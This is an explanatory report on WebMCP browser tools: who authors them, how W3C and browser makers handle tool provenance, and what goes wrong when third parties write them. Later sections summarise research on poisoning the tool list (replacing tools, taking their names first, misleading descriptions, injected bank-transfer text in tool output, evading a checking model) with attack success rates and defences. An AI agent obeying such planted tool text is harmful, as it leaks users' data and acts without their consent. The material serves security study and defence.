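The attribute most likely to cause harm is `toolautosubmit`, because it takes away the visitor's chance to check the form before it is submitted. The program adds it to search forms but not to checkouts. An air-freight company, however, might have a form that takes two airports and a date and books a cargo collection when submitted. This form has all the features of Speek's flight search, so the rules could name it `search_flights` and allow automatic submission. An agent using the tool to compare dates for a traveller might then book several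 collections by mistake.

The form's `method` is one possible warning sign, because web developers conventionally use GET for requests that only fetch information and POST for those that may change something. Speek's flight form uses POST and still receives `toolautosubmit`, so the program evidently doesn't treat POST as a reason to wait for the visitor. A stricter rule would make visitors press the button on the many harmless search forms that also use POST, but that seems a minor inconvenience compared with an accidental booking.

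Other mistakes would do less damage. If the program mistook a flight search for a checkout, the visitor would just have to press Submit themselves. If it described a field incorrectly, the form might reject the agent's entry. Speek doesn't report how often the rules misclassify forms, so it is hard to say how common either kind of error would be.

Authorship is also harder to assign here than with Cloudflare's packs. The site's developer wrote the form and the code that handles it, and a Fastly engineer wrote the rules. But the description of the air-freight form may have reached agents without anyone reading it first. If Fastly changed a rule, the descriptions could change on every site that used that rule, even where the forms had stayed the same for years.

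Speek also proposes that the same service insert the origin trial token and check that the page's headers allow WebMCP. The edge proxy would then complete the technical steps for opting a site in to the trial. Speek argues that few sites will take those steps soon, which is probably true. But an owner who has never heard of WebMCP hasn't agreed to it, so Fastly would need to ask before doing this on customers' sites.

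In the post, Speek also suggests correcting the standard attributes that Chrome uses to build a tool's schema, such as those that mark a field as required or as a date. Unlike `toolname`, which visitors never see, these attributes affect people as well as agents. If the program wrongly marked a phone number field as required, it could stop a customer from submitting the form without one.

WebMCP's form attributes are less settled than its JavaScript interface. In November, the unofficial guide webmcp.org noted that the specification defined only the JavaScript version and that the form version was still in progress. Chrome supports the attributes anyway, and Microsoft documents them for Edge.

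### cf-webmcp: the owner writes one file

With *cf-webmcp*, a small independent project, the site's owner decides what each tool is called and what it does. basgr (2026) describes it as a Worker, a program that runs on Cloudflare's servers, and states that the project is not connected with Cloudflare. The owner lists the tools in a single settings file and deploys the Worker in front of the site. The Worker can then add a script that registers tools, as Cloudflare's bridge does, and can add tool attributes to forms, as Fastly's program does. It takes the form attributes from the owner's settings file instead of guessing them.

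When an agent calls one of the script's tools, the Worker fetches the data and returns it. According to cf-webmcp's *Documentation*, the Worker does not pass the visitor's cookies to the origin server on these requests. Such a tool can search a public catalogue but can't use the visitor's login to look up their orders, which avoids the cookie problem described above. The form tools do use the visitor's session, because the browser submits those forms in the usual way.

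The Worker also advertises the tools in places an owner might not expect. It publishes a list at `/.well-known/webmcp.json`, adds a header to every response (even images and PDFs) and inserts text into `robots.txt`, the site's file of instructions for crawlers. All three features are on by default, and the owner can turn each one off in the settings file. The project may need updating before use, since its description still refers to `navigator.modelContext`, a name Chromium has removed.

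Keeping everything in one file makes authorship easier to trace. If the owner stores the file with the rest of the site's code, the version history will show who wrote each description and when. Cloudflare's switch and Fastly's rules don't leave such a record in the site's own files.

Someone who inspects the finished page won't see that history. basgr tested a demonstration page with Lighthouse, Google's tool for auditing web pages. The page had three tools from the Worker's script, one form the Worker had labelled and one form basgr had labelled by hand, and Lighthouse found all five.

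## Can a browser or an agent tell who wrote a tool?

Neither a browser nor an agent can reliably tell who wrote a tool. A browser can give an agent the web origin a tool came from, but every script running in a page shares that page's origin, whoever wrote it. If a shop's developer, its platform and an advertiser each use a script to add a tool to the same product page, all three tools have the origin `https://shop.example`.

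The browser has a little more information about who wrote a tool than the agent does. It holds each tool's definition and code, and it links the tool to the document that registered it. While a script is running, the browser can also trace the code to a file, which is how its developer tools show the file and line of an error. But when an agent calls `getTools()`, the list it gets includes each tool's window and web origin, but no file name or author.

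W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of the standards group's meeting on 14 May, records a decision that `getTools()` should return one flat list with information about each tool's source. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on the specification, said the list would show who registered the tool, by which he meant a window or an origin. That is enough to distinguish a page from a frame embedded in it, which was the problem under discussion, but not two scripts in the same page.

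The user usually sees less than the agent. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's tool list mentions no author. Kilian Valkhof, who develops software for testing WebMCP, thinks people as well as agents should be able to use a page's tools. *WebMCP is an exciting feature built for the wrong target* (Valkhof, 2026) includes a mock-up of Chrome with a "Page features" bar that lists them. A shopper could use such a bar to spot a tool that looked out of place, but would still have to guess where it came from.

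### One web origin, several authors

The table shows five ways a tool could reach the same shop page.

| Who wrote the tool | How it reaches the page | Web origin on the tool list |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's developer | The site's own script | `https://shop.example` |
| The shop's platform | A script the platform adds to every shop | `https://shop.example` |
| An advertiser | A script tag that loads code from `ads.example` | `https://shop.example` |
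| A supplier that runs the shop's MCP server | A bridge script added by an edge proxy | `https://shop.example` |
| An advertiser | A frame that loads a page from `ads.example` | `https://ads.example` |

The same advertiser appears twice, with different origins, because code in a frame keeps its own origin, while code loaded by a script tag takes the shop's. The shop may have chosen a frame or a script tag years ago without thinking about agents, perhaps by pasting in whatever snippet the advertiser supplied.

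An agent that judges tools by origin therefore has to treat the first four alike. If it refuses the tool from the advertiser's script because of its origin, it must also refuse the shop's own search tool. It may also tell the user that the shop offers a tool the shop's staff have never seen.

### How the group stopped scripts from removing each other's tools

In WebMCP's early design, any script could remove another script's tools by calling `provideContext()`, which cleared the list. François Beaufort reported the problem as issue 101. According to W3C's minutes of 5 March, Brandon Walderman of Microsoft proposed dropping the method, and the group agreed.

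Removing a single tool raised a similar question, which the group took up two weeks later as issue 130. By then it had agreed that an actor should not be able to unregister a tool it had not registered. According to W3C's minutes of 19 March, the group first planned to enforce this by having a script pass the whole tool definition to `unregisterTool()`. The browser would then compare each part with the registered definition. Because the definition includes the `execute` function, the script would need a reference to that exact function. Walderman objected that developers often write the definition inside the call that registers the tool and keep no reference to it, so they would be unable to remove their own tools.

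Nabors (2026) recounts in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that an abort signal replaced that version's `unregisterTool()` within weeks. On 26 November, Chrome for Developers still documented the signal as the way to remove a script's tool. MCP Playground's *WebMCP in 2026* (2026), a developer's guide to a draft it dates to 26 August, gives the same removal method.

In both designs, the browser checks that a script holds the right function or controller, without needing to identify whose script it is. The group could therefore protect tools from removal without recording who had added them, so the protection provides no evidence of authorship.

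It also has gaps. It doesn't cover form tools, so a script could remove one and should then be able to register a different tool under its name. A script that runs early enough can also replace `registerTool()` with its own version (known as monkey-patching), then inspect every later definition and change it before passing it on. In March, Farolino expected monkey-patching to happen if pages had no official way to list their tools. `getTools()` now gives them one, but a script can still monkey-patch for other reasons.

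#### When two tools want the same name

The rule against duplicate names protects whichever script registers first, so an advertiser's script could take the name `checkout` before the shop's own script does.

In May, the group agreed that `registerTool()` should return a promise, a standard JavaScript object for a result that arrives later, partly so that scripts could handle failures more easily. A shop developer who checks the promise will learn that the name `checkout` is already taken. If they then look up the existing tool, they will see its description and the shop's own web origin, but not who registered it.

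The rule also catches only exact matches. A page could offer both Shopify's `search_catalog` and a hand-written `search_catalogue`, and a language model would have to choose between them by their descriptions. The next section describes how researchers tested what happens when someone exploits this.

### The advertiser's "real checkout tool"

Embedded frames caused a longer argument. In the 2025 proposal by Walderman and colleagues, only a top-level page, such as the one in a browser tab, could offer tools. That left out sites whose main content sits inside a frame. Issue 57 was about whether frames should be able to offer tools too. Victor Huang, who set out the use cases, also wanted frames to be able to call each other's tools.

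Johann Hofmann objected at the March meeting with the example of an advertiser that registers a tool and describes it as "the real checkout tool". An agent looking for a way to pay might use it. Farolino replied that a frame should need the surrounding page's permission to offer tools.

Hofmann pointed out that this would protect only one side. A bank might let other sites embed its payment page, and a hostile site could then steer an agent into using the bank's tools, so the bank would have to opt in too. The group resolved to explore a two-way opt-in based on Document Policy, a proposed way for a page and its frames to negotiate restrictions, and ruled out a wildcard that would admit every site.

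A month later it chose another mechanism for the same purpose. W3C's minutes of 16 April record the decision to combine Permissions Policy, which browsers already use to control what frames may do, with a setting called `exposedTo`. The shop gives its consent in the tag that embeds the frame:

```html
<iframe src="https://ads.example/offer" allow="tools"></iframe>
```

The frame's developer uses `exposedTo` to list the other origins that may discover a tool. Microsoft warns that the permission on the frame does not by itself share every tool across origins, and advises sites to grant the permission only to content they trust.

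This works well for Hofmann's advertiser as long as the advertisement stays in a frame. The shop can withhold the permission. If it grants the permission, the tool's entry gives `https://ads.example` as its origin, and an agent can treat the tool with suspicion. But if the shop loads the advertiser's code with a script tag, neither setting applies, and the "real checkout tool" appears with the shop's own origin.

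Yoav Weiss, who deploys WebMCP on Shopify's storefronts, opened issue 159 on the group's list, "Protecting tools from 3P scripts in the top-level context" ("3P" means third-party). But when the issue came up on 16 April, the group discussed frames, and the resolution separates origins but not scripts that share an origin. Shopify's position is also slightly awkward, because a merchant could reasonably count Shopify's own script among the third-party ones.

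Hofmann also warned that a tool in a frame might behave well until people trusted it and then change, an attack known as a rug pull. A permission for an origin can't prevent this, because it covers whatever the frame offers later as well as what it offered when the shop agreed.

### What a stack trace can prove

A developer who wants to know more can look at a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress at a given moment. If the developer captures one when a script calls `registerTool()`, it might include a line like this:

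```
at addTools (https://shop.example/assets/app.js:1:48213)
```

The line places the call at character 48,213 of the first line of `app.js`, which is good evidence of where the call happened. If the address had been `https://ads.example/tag.js`, the shop would have known which supplier to ask.

Tracing a tool to its script file helps less on the many sites that use a bundler, a program that packs a site's own code and dozens of outside libraries into one compressed file. The shop's search tool and a tool from a chat library could both trace back to `app.js`. A source map, a file that matches positions in the bundle to the original source files, can separate them if the shop's build process produces one and keeps it up to date. Even then, it shows which library a tool came from but not who approved that library.

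Tag managers can also make it harder to tell who wrote a tool. If a marketer uses one to load a supplier's file, the trace should still include that file's address. If the marketer pastes the supplier's code into the tag manager instead, the code may run as part of the page with no file of its own. The trace may then point to the page or to the tag manager's script, and it might not include the name of either the supplier or the marketer.

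Tools that come through Cloudflare's bridge are even harder to attribute. A stack trace for the shop's `order_status` tool would lead only to the bridge script, which received the tool's description from the MCP server as data. Because a stack trace lists code, it would not show who wrote the description.

Form tools may have no trace, because no script in the page makes a call when Fastly's program writes `toolname` into a form before the page reaches the visitor. In an August comment on a related W3C issue, Farolino (2026) described an extreme case in which a document with scripting switched off could still register form tools, and an ordinary document could then run them. Chromium's developers had received a request to prevent this.

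A malicious script can also make a trace misleading. In Chrome, it can generate code while the page is running, with a comment that sets the file name shown in traces. A script can instead pass its tool to a harmless helper function, which then makes the final call. An owner who suspects an attack therefore needs other evidence. A trace is most useful for finding tools added by accident or by a forgotten supplier, which are probably the most common kinds of unexplained tool.

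### Could a tool carry proof of its author?

The W3C group's minutes of 19 February mention a proposal that touches on this question. It is issue 96, on trust between agents and tools, and its title includes identity, scoped permissions and delegation. Several mechanisms could help prove authorship, and each would solve a different part of the problem.

#### A permanent identity

Each tool could have an identifier, such as `shopify.com/update_cart`, that stayed the same when its name or description changed. This would distinguish two tools called `search` and let an owner follow one tool through several versions. At the March meeting, Hofmann suggested a modest version of this for frames, in which every browser would combine names in one standard way to keep duplicates apart.

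However, an identifier doesn't prove who wrote a tool. If tool authors choose their own identifiers, an advertiser's script can use `shopify.com/update_cart` as easily as Shopify can. The browser could prevent forgery by issuing the identifiers itself, but they would then be arbitrary labels that don't identify the author.

#### A record of the registering script

The browser could store the address of the script that called `registerTool()`, along with a hash of the file, and include both in the tool list. This needs no cooperation from tool authors. In the table above, this information would distinguish the advertiser's script from the shop's and would often also identify the platform's script.

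It would have most of the same weaknesses as stack traces, including with bundles, pasted snippets and bridge scripts at the shop's own address. A more basic problem is that scripts in one page can interfere with each other, so a tool from a trusted file may still run code that another script has altered. If agents skipped confirmations for tools from "the shop's own script", an attacker would have a good reason to tamper with that script's functions.

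That is a strong argument against using the record to decide which tools are safe, but a much weaker one against keeping it. A shop trying to find out why a strange tool appeared would still find a file name useful, even if a skilled attacker could have faked it.

#### A signed definition

A tool author could sign the definition with a private key, and an agent could use the matching public key to check that nobody had changed it. For example, the supplier that runs the shop's MCP server could sign `order_status`, and Cloudflare's bridge could pass on the signature with the description. The agent could then confirm that the text came from the supplier, which it can't do with a stack trace.

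However, the signature would cover only the tool's text, not what the tool does. An advertiser's script could copy the signed definition, attach its own `execute` function and register the result before the bridge does. The agent would then find a valid signature on a tool that runs the advertiser's code.

Signing the code as well would help, but a tool's code usually depends on other code. For example, Shopify could sign `update_cart`, which calls the page's `updateCart` function, but the theme's developer is allowed to replace that function. An agent that checked Shopify's signature could still run the theme developer's code.

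A change under discussion would weaken text signatures. According to W3C's minutes of 25 June, the group decided to sketch a way to update the parts of a tool that the model never reads. Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla had argued that swapping only the callback, the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, would be useful because it leaves the model's context unchanged. A signature on the name and description would still match after such a swap, even if the tool now did something else.

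Agents would also need to know whose keys to accept. A valid signature from an unknown company shows that the company wrote the description, but not that the shop wanted the tool.

Recording which script registered each tool looks like the best of these remedies to start with, because browsers could do it without waiting for thousands of tool authors. Signatures would suit a few large providers whose tools appear on many sites. Neither remedy would show who at the shop switched a tool on, so the shop would still have to record that itself.

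### Where the standards bodies and browser makers stand

WebKit, the team that builds the engine in Apple's Safari, formally opposed WebMCP on 11 June, according to *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026). Its main reason is that if an agent struggles with a site, the page's own markup is at fault, as Mike Wyrzykowski explains in a quote in Grigsby's *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (2026). WebKit wants to improve HTML and the labels that screen readers use, so that people with disabilities benefit along with agents.

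WebKit also objects that agents choose tools by descriptions nobody can verify, which bears more directly on authorship. *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* reproduces the passage, in which WebKit quotes the specification itself: there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". An agent that can't check what a tool does might at least benefit from knowing who wrote the description, but the origin doesn't identify the writer.

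WebKit's alternative would not identify authors either. A third-party script can add a misleading button to a page, just as it can add a tool. But the button is visible, so a customer or an employee might notice it and complain.

The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole, had not reached a final position by late October. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of its review, shows that members were divided. Christian Liebel liked the proposal, while Marcos Cáceres thought it was very bad for the web's architecture. Cáceres has also contributed to WebKit's position, so his objections and WebKit's are not entirely independent.

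On 26 October, Liebel posted the TAG's interim concerns. Members worried that sites would describe their functions to agents in a way that people and screen readers could not access, and that users might not know which tools existed unless they asked the agent. Some wanted the group to finish the form-based version before browsers shipped the JavaScript one. The comment did not cover how to tell which script in a page had written a tool. That question might fit better in the separate document the TAG plans on agents that browse the web, which will cover security, privacy and the delegation of identity.

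Farolino has argued that many of the security problems should be handled at a different level, because agents already use websites and can put private data in the wrong place without WebMCP. Matthew Atkinson of the TAG accepted the point but replied that a new web feature should improve on the existing situation. For authorship, Atkinson's argument seems stronger. An agent that clicks buttons has never had a list of named functions with a source attached to each. WebMCP created that list, so its designers are well placed to decide what the source field should contain.

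Farolino also defended the JavaScript version with figures from Chrome's trial. By early August, pages had registered tools by script about 172 million times and by form only about 20,000 times, which Farolino took as a sign of what developers prefer. But one developer's tools can be counted many times, because every new page registers its tools again. nekuda had found the same ten tools on every page of the Shopify stores it checked. At ten tools a page, about 17 million page views would produce the whole total. The figure may mostly reflect what one platform's engineers prefer, and Chrome's count, like the tool list, doesn't distinguish tools by author.

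Mozilla's view has shifted and may shift again. In June, a Mozilla reviewer proposed a neutral position. Farolino (2026) told the TAG on 6 August that Mozilla supported the JavaScript interface specifically and had opinions about its design. Farolino is one of WebMCP's main proponents, so this report is weaker evidence than a statement from Mozilla. In October, Farolino was working with Mozilla on changes to the interface and asked the TAG to wait for Mozilla's updated position. The TAG agreed to take that position into account.

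The more specialised reviews were also unfinished when the group last reported on them. W3C's minutes of 20 August record that the privacy reviewers had not yet responded officially. The security groups had discussed WebMCP twice in July, and a threat model, which describes who might attack a system and how, was still a draft.

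## What can go wrong when someone else writes the tool?

A tool from an outside author can cause trouble accidentally or deliberately. The problems reported from live sites by early December 2026 were accidents, such as a variable-name clash in Shopify's script that broke a feature of opal's shop. Researchers have shown on test pages that deliberate attacks can also work, some in nearly every run.

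### Honest faults in supplied tools

A delivery company might supply many shops with a tool called `check_slots`, which looks up free delivery times and holds each one for ten minutes so nobody else can take it. If the tool's author thinks of this as a lookup and sets `readOnlyHint` to true, an agent comparing delivery times may hold a dozen slots without asking anyone. Chrome (2026) recommends the label because it helps agents decide when to ask for confirmation, so a wrong label can lead an agent to skip a confirmation the user needed. Leaving the label off a tool that only looks things up is less harmful, since the user just gets one unnecessary prompt.

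A correct label can also make a tool seem safer than it is. `getFavoriteProducts`, an example in the same guidance, doesn't change anything, but it reveals what a customer likes. A merchant who reviews only the tools that make changes would miss it.

In a comment on a W3C security issue, Jones called for a separate layer that tests intent against results. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experimental system with such a check. It compares what a running tool does, such as sending a network request or changing the page, with what the tool's author declared, and lowers the tool's trust rating if the two differ. The check comes too late for the first call, because the tool has already run. It might also flag honest tools. The paper's example of a mismatch is a read-only tool that makes a network request, which an ordinary product search also does.

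#### Asking for too much

The slide deck *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) compares a dress search tool that asks only for the size and price range it needs with one that also asks for the shopper's age, location and whether they are pregnant. An agent may know all of this from stored preferences and fill it in to be helpful, whereas a person filling in a form would probably wonder why a dress shop was asking.

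Huang presented this as a way for a site to deliberately profile anonymous visitors, but a supplier can write the same schema without that intent. A supplier that writes one tool for thousands of shops may include a date-of-birth field because wine merchants need it. A candle shop using the tool then receives dates of birth it never wanted and has to protect them. Making the field optional may not help, because an agent that has the date can still send it.

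Ambiguous tool names are a milder problem. Huang gives the example of a tool called `finalizeCart`, which could mean "show me the final cart" or "buy everything in it". Huang noted that this isn't really a security concern, and asked whether sites should have to test their tool names and descriptions with different agents and in different languages. A merchant can't easily run such tests on names a supplier chose, and may not know when the supplier changes one.

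#### Tools that outlive their page

nekuda had already found that some of Shopify's tools failed on some pages. A tool can also run without an error and do the wrong thing, because its author wrote it for a page the visitor has left. This can happen on sites that swap their content without loading a new page, if no script removes the old tool.

Suppose a wish-list app registers a tool called `save_this_product` while the customer is looking at boots, and the tool's code stores the boots as the product to save. The customer moves on to socks and asks the agent to save them. If the old tool is still registered, the agent calls it and saves the boots. Programmers call this a stale closure. In June, the W3C group was still working out what concrete problems stale closures cause and whether developers could solve them without a change to WebMCP. The app's maker would have trouble solving them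 because every shop's theme may handle the switch from boots to socks differently.

#### Text written by strangers

A tool can work correctly and still pass on a prompt injection, such as one in a customer's comment. Chrome (2026) calls this a contaminated output. Manic (2026), in *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents Can Be Used To Hijack Them*, considers this the main danger in WebMCP, ahead of malicious sites.

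A supplier often can't know whether its tool needs a warning. A tool that returns product descriptions is fairly safe in a shop where staff write them, but in a marketplace any seller can write them, so the tool should carry `untrustedContentHint`. If the supplier registers the same definition in both places, the definition will be wrong in one of them.

Removing a tool doesn't remove the text it has already returned. Lee and colleagues tested this by having a tool on one page return instructions for a bank transfer, then moving the agent to a second page. The attack succeeded in 80% of runs. When their system deleted the tool during the move, the attack still succeeded in 70%, because the text was already in the agent's conversation history. In the runs where the user's own task then failed, the agent had stopped to ask the user to confirm a transfer that existed only in the injected text.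 The success rate fell to zero only when the system also stopped trusting anything the deleted tool had returned.

### How researchers tested deliberate attacks

The same team had published a broader set of attacks in June, in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026). They assumed that an attacker had compromised a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising kit or a file from a content delivery network. The script could run any code in the page and change the tools an agent found there. The attacker wanted the agent to call a malicious tool and hand over data, preferably while the user's task appeared to finish normally.

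The researchers gave agents four tasks, each with three legitimate tools to call in a fixed order. In the mildest task, the agent searched for articles on AI safety, opened one and saved it to a knowledge base. In the second, it fetched a week's sales figures, wrote a report and emailed it to managers. In the third, it checked out at a shop with a discount code, and in the fourth, it updated a graphics driver. The researchers ran the tasks with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

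An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and sent task-related data to the attacker's server. In this testbed, any call to the malicious tool sent the data immediately, so the attack success rate is roughly how often the agent chose that tool. The researchers recorded separately whether the agent finished the user's task, so a run could count as both a successful attack and a completed task.

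| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a tool already on the list | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Take a tool's name before the real one registers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Add a tool with a misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Put the misleading text in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
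| Combine several methods | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

Replacing a tool or taking its name almost always worked, but it usually kept the agent from finishing the task. The agent called what it took to be the first tool in the sequence and then stalled. If this froze a checkout, the customer would at least know something had gone wrong.

A misleading description worked less often but seems much harder to notice, though Lee and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice it. The legitimate tools stayed in place, and the description presented the attacker's tool as one more step in the normal procedure. An agent that followed the description took the extra step and then continued with the task, so the managers could receive their sales report as usual while the attacker received the data.

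The low completion figures for the first two attacks are not reassuring, because the researchers attributed them to the simple design of their malicious tools. They pointed out that an attacker who knew what the original tool returned could imitate it and let the task continue. Their August experiments also showed that completion is a poor way to detect an attack. With a misleading description on the page and no defence, agents finished 66 of 80 tasks, against 61 of 80 with no attack, so a shop that watched only its completed orders would have noticed nothing wrong. Lee and colleagues traced the difference to the checkout task, where the malicious tool's name happened to guide the agent through more of the steps.

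Better models may help with some of this. The researchers also ran two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and misleading descriptions succeeded in 74% of those runs, compared with 59% for the three newer ones. The improvement came from Claude, where the success rate fell from 75% to 38%, while for GPT it rose from 72% to 78%. Replaced tools and stolen names worked every time on both older models and almost as often on the newer ones. When an agent finds only one tool under the name it expects, it has little evidence that anything is wrong, however capable its model is.

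#### When the tool appears

A malicious tool did more damage the earlier it arrived. The researchers added their misleading tools at three points in the task:

| When the tool appeared | Misleading description | Very long description | Combined methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent had any sensitive data | 82% | 38% | 68% |
| After that, but before the final action | 62% | 12% | 55% |
| Immediately before the final action | 28% | 0% | 30% |

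Attacks that replaced a tool succeeded in every run when the attacker finished the swap before the agent started, and in none when the swap finished at any of three later points.

Lee and colleagues concluded that the swap has to happen before the agent first calls the real tool. But two of the three failed swaps also came before that call, one just after the agent had read the tool list and the other just after it had chosen a tool. These results suggest a stricter condition, that the swap had to be in place before the agent read the list. That is hard to reconcile with the 94% in the main experiment, where the swap took place during the task, after a preset trigger. The researchers note that the two set-ups differ but don't explain the gap.

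#### Which part of the definition misleads

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the task and the malicious tool's behaviour the same and changed the fields of its definition one or two at a time. These are the success rates:

| Field used to mislead | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 100% | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| `readOnlyHint` | 60% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
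| Input schema | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Description and `readOnlyHint` | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Description and input schema | 100% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

The models differed most in how they responded to the schema. Gemini followed hints in the schema's field descriptions every time, and the other two did not follow them. Adding the schema hints to a misleading description cut the attack's success rate against Claude from 100% to 0%, so extra persuasion may sometimes make a model less likely to comply. When the researchers padded the description to 1,203 words, Claude also finished the real task in all forty runs without using the malicious tool.

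In the wider set of tests, a tool that relied on a false `readOnlyHint` label succeeded in only 6% of runs, so the 87% for that label may overstate how easily a single false label attracts an agent. Claude's success rate dropped from 100% in the first test to 8% in the wider set, and Gemini's from 100% to 0%.

The tool's name may explain much of the difference. Every version in the table had the same name, which suggested routine office record-keeping. The neutral comparison version scored 0%, but it had a more technical name. Because the table has no version with the office-like name and no other cue, we can't tell how much of the 87% is due to the label. The researchers found that this kind of name could attract an agent even when the description was neutral. In the wider set of tests, they credited a plausible office name alone with success in 39% of runs. The two tests also differed in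 scope, since the 6% is an average over four tasks and the 87% comes from one. A false `readOnlyHint` probably makes a plausible tool more attractive, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Reassuringly, none of the three models ever called a tool the researchers had added with a bland name and description, so agents don't call an unexplained tool just because it is on the page.

### How far the results apply to real browsers

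Lee and colleagues loaded a polyfill, a script that imitates a browser feature, instead of using Chrome's own WebMCP, and connected the models to the page through a separate program. A finished product has more safeguards. For example, ChatGPT asks the user before a purchase, which might have stopped some of the checkout attacks.

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared web agents built from different combinations of model and harness, the software that reads pages, plans and carries out actions. The attacks it describes used malicious requests, injected instructions and deceptive page designs, not WebMCP tools. Across the open-source harnesses, 32.55% of attacks succeeded, and attacks succeeded less often against the commercial agents. Both the model and the harness had a significant effect, so an attack success rate measured with one experimental client may not hold for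 another product, even one that runs the same model.

Some of the June attacks also seem more likely than others to work in Chrome. A script that replaces a tool there needs the `AbortController` that the tool's own code used. Lee and colleagues assumed that the attacker could trigger this controller, but didn't explain how the attacker would get it. A careless developer might leave it where any script can reach it, or a script that loads early enough could intercept it, but other shops would be safe from replacement. Taking a tool's name before the shop does requires no access to the controller, so this attack should work more easily in Chrome.

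The driver update is the least realistic of the four tasks, because a web page can't normally install a driver. Newer models have also replaced all three that the study tested. The percentages are good evidence that these methods can work, but they don't reliably show how often the methods would work against the agents people use now.

### Two defences, and the trouble with web origins

Lee and colleagues also built two simple defences. To guard against replaced tools and stolen names, their client recorded each tool's web origin and rejected any later tool with the same name from a different origin. To guard against misleading descriptions, it intercepted calls to tools from third-party origins and limited which fields the agent could send them. The matching defence reduced the success rate of each of the five attacks to 0%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before.

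In most of these attempts, the agent still called the tool the attacker intended, but no data reached the attacker's server. Ordinary software can reliably drop a field before sending it, even though nobody can guarantee that a misleading description will never affect what a model does. The same limit would also help with unintentional faults, because if the candle shop's search tool may receive only a search term, it won't receive a date of birth.

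Both defences work only if the attacker's tool has a different web origin from the shop's. A tool from a compromised script in the shop's own page has the same origin, so under these rules the client would not reject it or limit the data it sent. Lee and colleagues simulated the origin check in their client, so the 0% shows what these rules could achieve if the client could reliably identify each tool's origin.

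The rule about names also fails when an attacker takes a name first. The shop's own tool then comes later, so a client that followed the rule as described would reject it and keep the attacker's. The test client presumably knew which origin to expect.

The researchers addressed the problem in August and concluded that rules based on origin labels "always" fail against a script that shares the page's origin. Misleading descriptions succeeded in 71 of 80 runs when labels were the only defence, compared with 69 of 80 with no defence.

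Lee and colleagues tried ownership handles instead. When a script registers a tool, the system gives it a secret that no other script can forge, and only a script with that secret can overwrite or remove the tool. With handles, successful attempts by an attacker to overwrite or remove a tool fell from 20 out of 20 to none. But the attacker's script also gets a valid handle for every tool it registers. Handles protect the shop's `checkout` tool once it is registered, but they don't stop an attacker from registering that name first or adding a second tool with a persuasive description.

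The August system also had a second model read each description before the main agent could act on it. This check stopped all 80 misleading descriptions in the standard test. When the researchers simulated an attacker who knew the second model's instructions and could learn from each attempt, 15 of 16 descriptions got through, typically after one rewrite.

Lee and colleagues recommend two additions to WebMCP to close the remaining gap. The browser itself should identify the script behind each tool, and the site should declare which suppliers it trusts, much as it can already use a Content Security Policy to list where its page may load code from. The declaration matters because a browser can observe that a shop loaded an advertiser's script, but not whether the shop meant to let the advertiser write a checkout tool. The researchers haven't tested either addition.

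### Does a tool give a hostile script any new power?

A hostile script in a shop's page can do harm without an agent. It can copy a customer's address as they type it, change the price on the screen or press the order button. On this view, a site with a compromised script has a serious problem whether or not it offers tools, and offering them adds little risk.

Some people close to WebMCP have made similar arguments, though mostly about other routes into the page. At a W3C meeting in December 2025, James Garbutt said that an agent could already write and inject a script that did as much damage as a tool could. Brandon Walderman accepted the point but replied that few mainstream users would do such things, and that for everyone else the browser could intervene and ask for consent. Chrome's security guidance notes that the threat from malicious content exists without WebMCP. According to Search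 Engine Journal's *WebMCP can be used to hijack AI agents, Chrome warns*, the guidance also notes that browser extensions with the right permissions can already manipulate a page with their own JavaScript.

The opposing argument is that a tool can get information from the agent that the shop's scripts normally don't have. According to Huang, an agent can inherit the user's identity from the browser, hold personal preferences, browsing history and even payment details, and use information from several websites at once. Suppose a customer has told an agent that their sister is pregnant and asks it to find her a present. The shop's page doesn't contain that fact, so even a hostile script can't read it there, but the agent may pass it to a tool whose schema has a field for pregnancy.

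The agent may also be able to act where the script can't. A browser stops a script on `https://shop.example` from reading the customer's bank account in another tab, but an agent may be able to visit both sites. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the resulting attacks to cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, two old ways of misusing a visitor's access to a site. Web developers spent years building defences against both, and the security firm argues that browser makers have weakened those defences by adding agents without proper isolation. In its notice for the WebMCP trial, Chromium acknowledged that an attacker could make an agent give away sensitive information and left agents to implement the safeguards.

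Tools also let people who can't run code on the shop's site put text in front of an agent that is signed in as the customer. The supplier that runs the shop's MCP server can change a description that Cloudflare's bridge then registers, and a stranger can write a review that a search tool returns. Reviewers could already reach agents that read the page directly, so this access is newer for the supplier.

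The June study can't settle the argument, because Lee and colleagues counted any task-related data that reached the attacker. In the checkout task, the agent had a delivery address and a payment method. A customer shopping by hand would have typed both into the page, where a hostile script could have copied them. A better test would give the agent a fact that appears nowhere on the page and check whether it reaches the attacker.

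The sceptics are right about anything already in the page. A shop that worries about its tools while it loads twenty unchecked scripts has its priorities wrong, and turning WebMCP off wouldn't make those scripts safe. But the other side is right about whatever the agent knows or can do beyond the page, where the risk varies with the agent. Little is at risk with an agent that starts each task with an empty browser and no memory, but a great deal is at risk with one that can read its user's email. The shop usually can't tell which kind is visiting, so it makes sense to plan for the agent with more access.

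### Has anyone been attacked this way?

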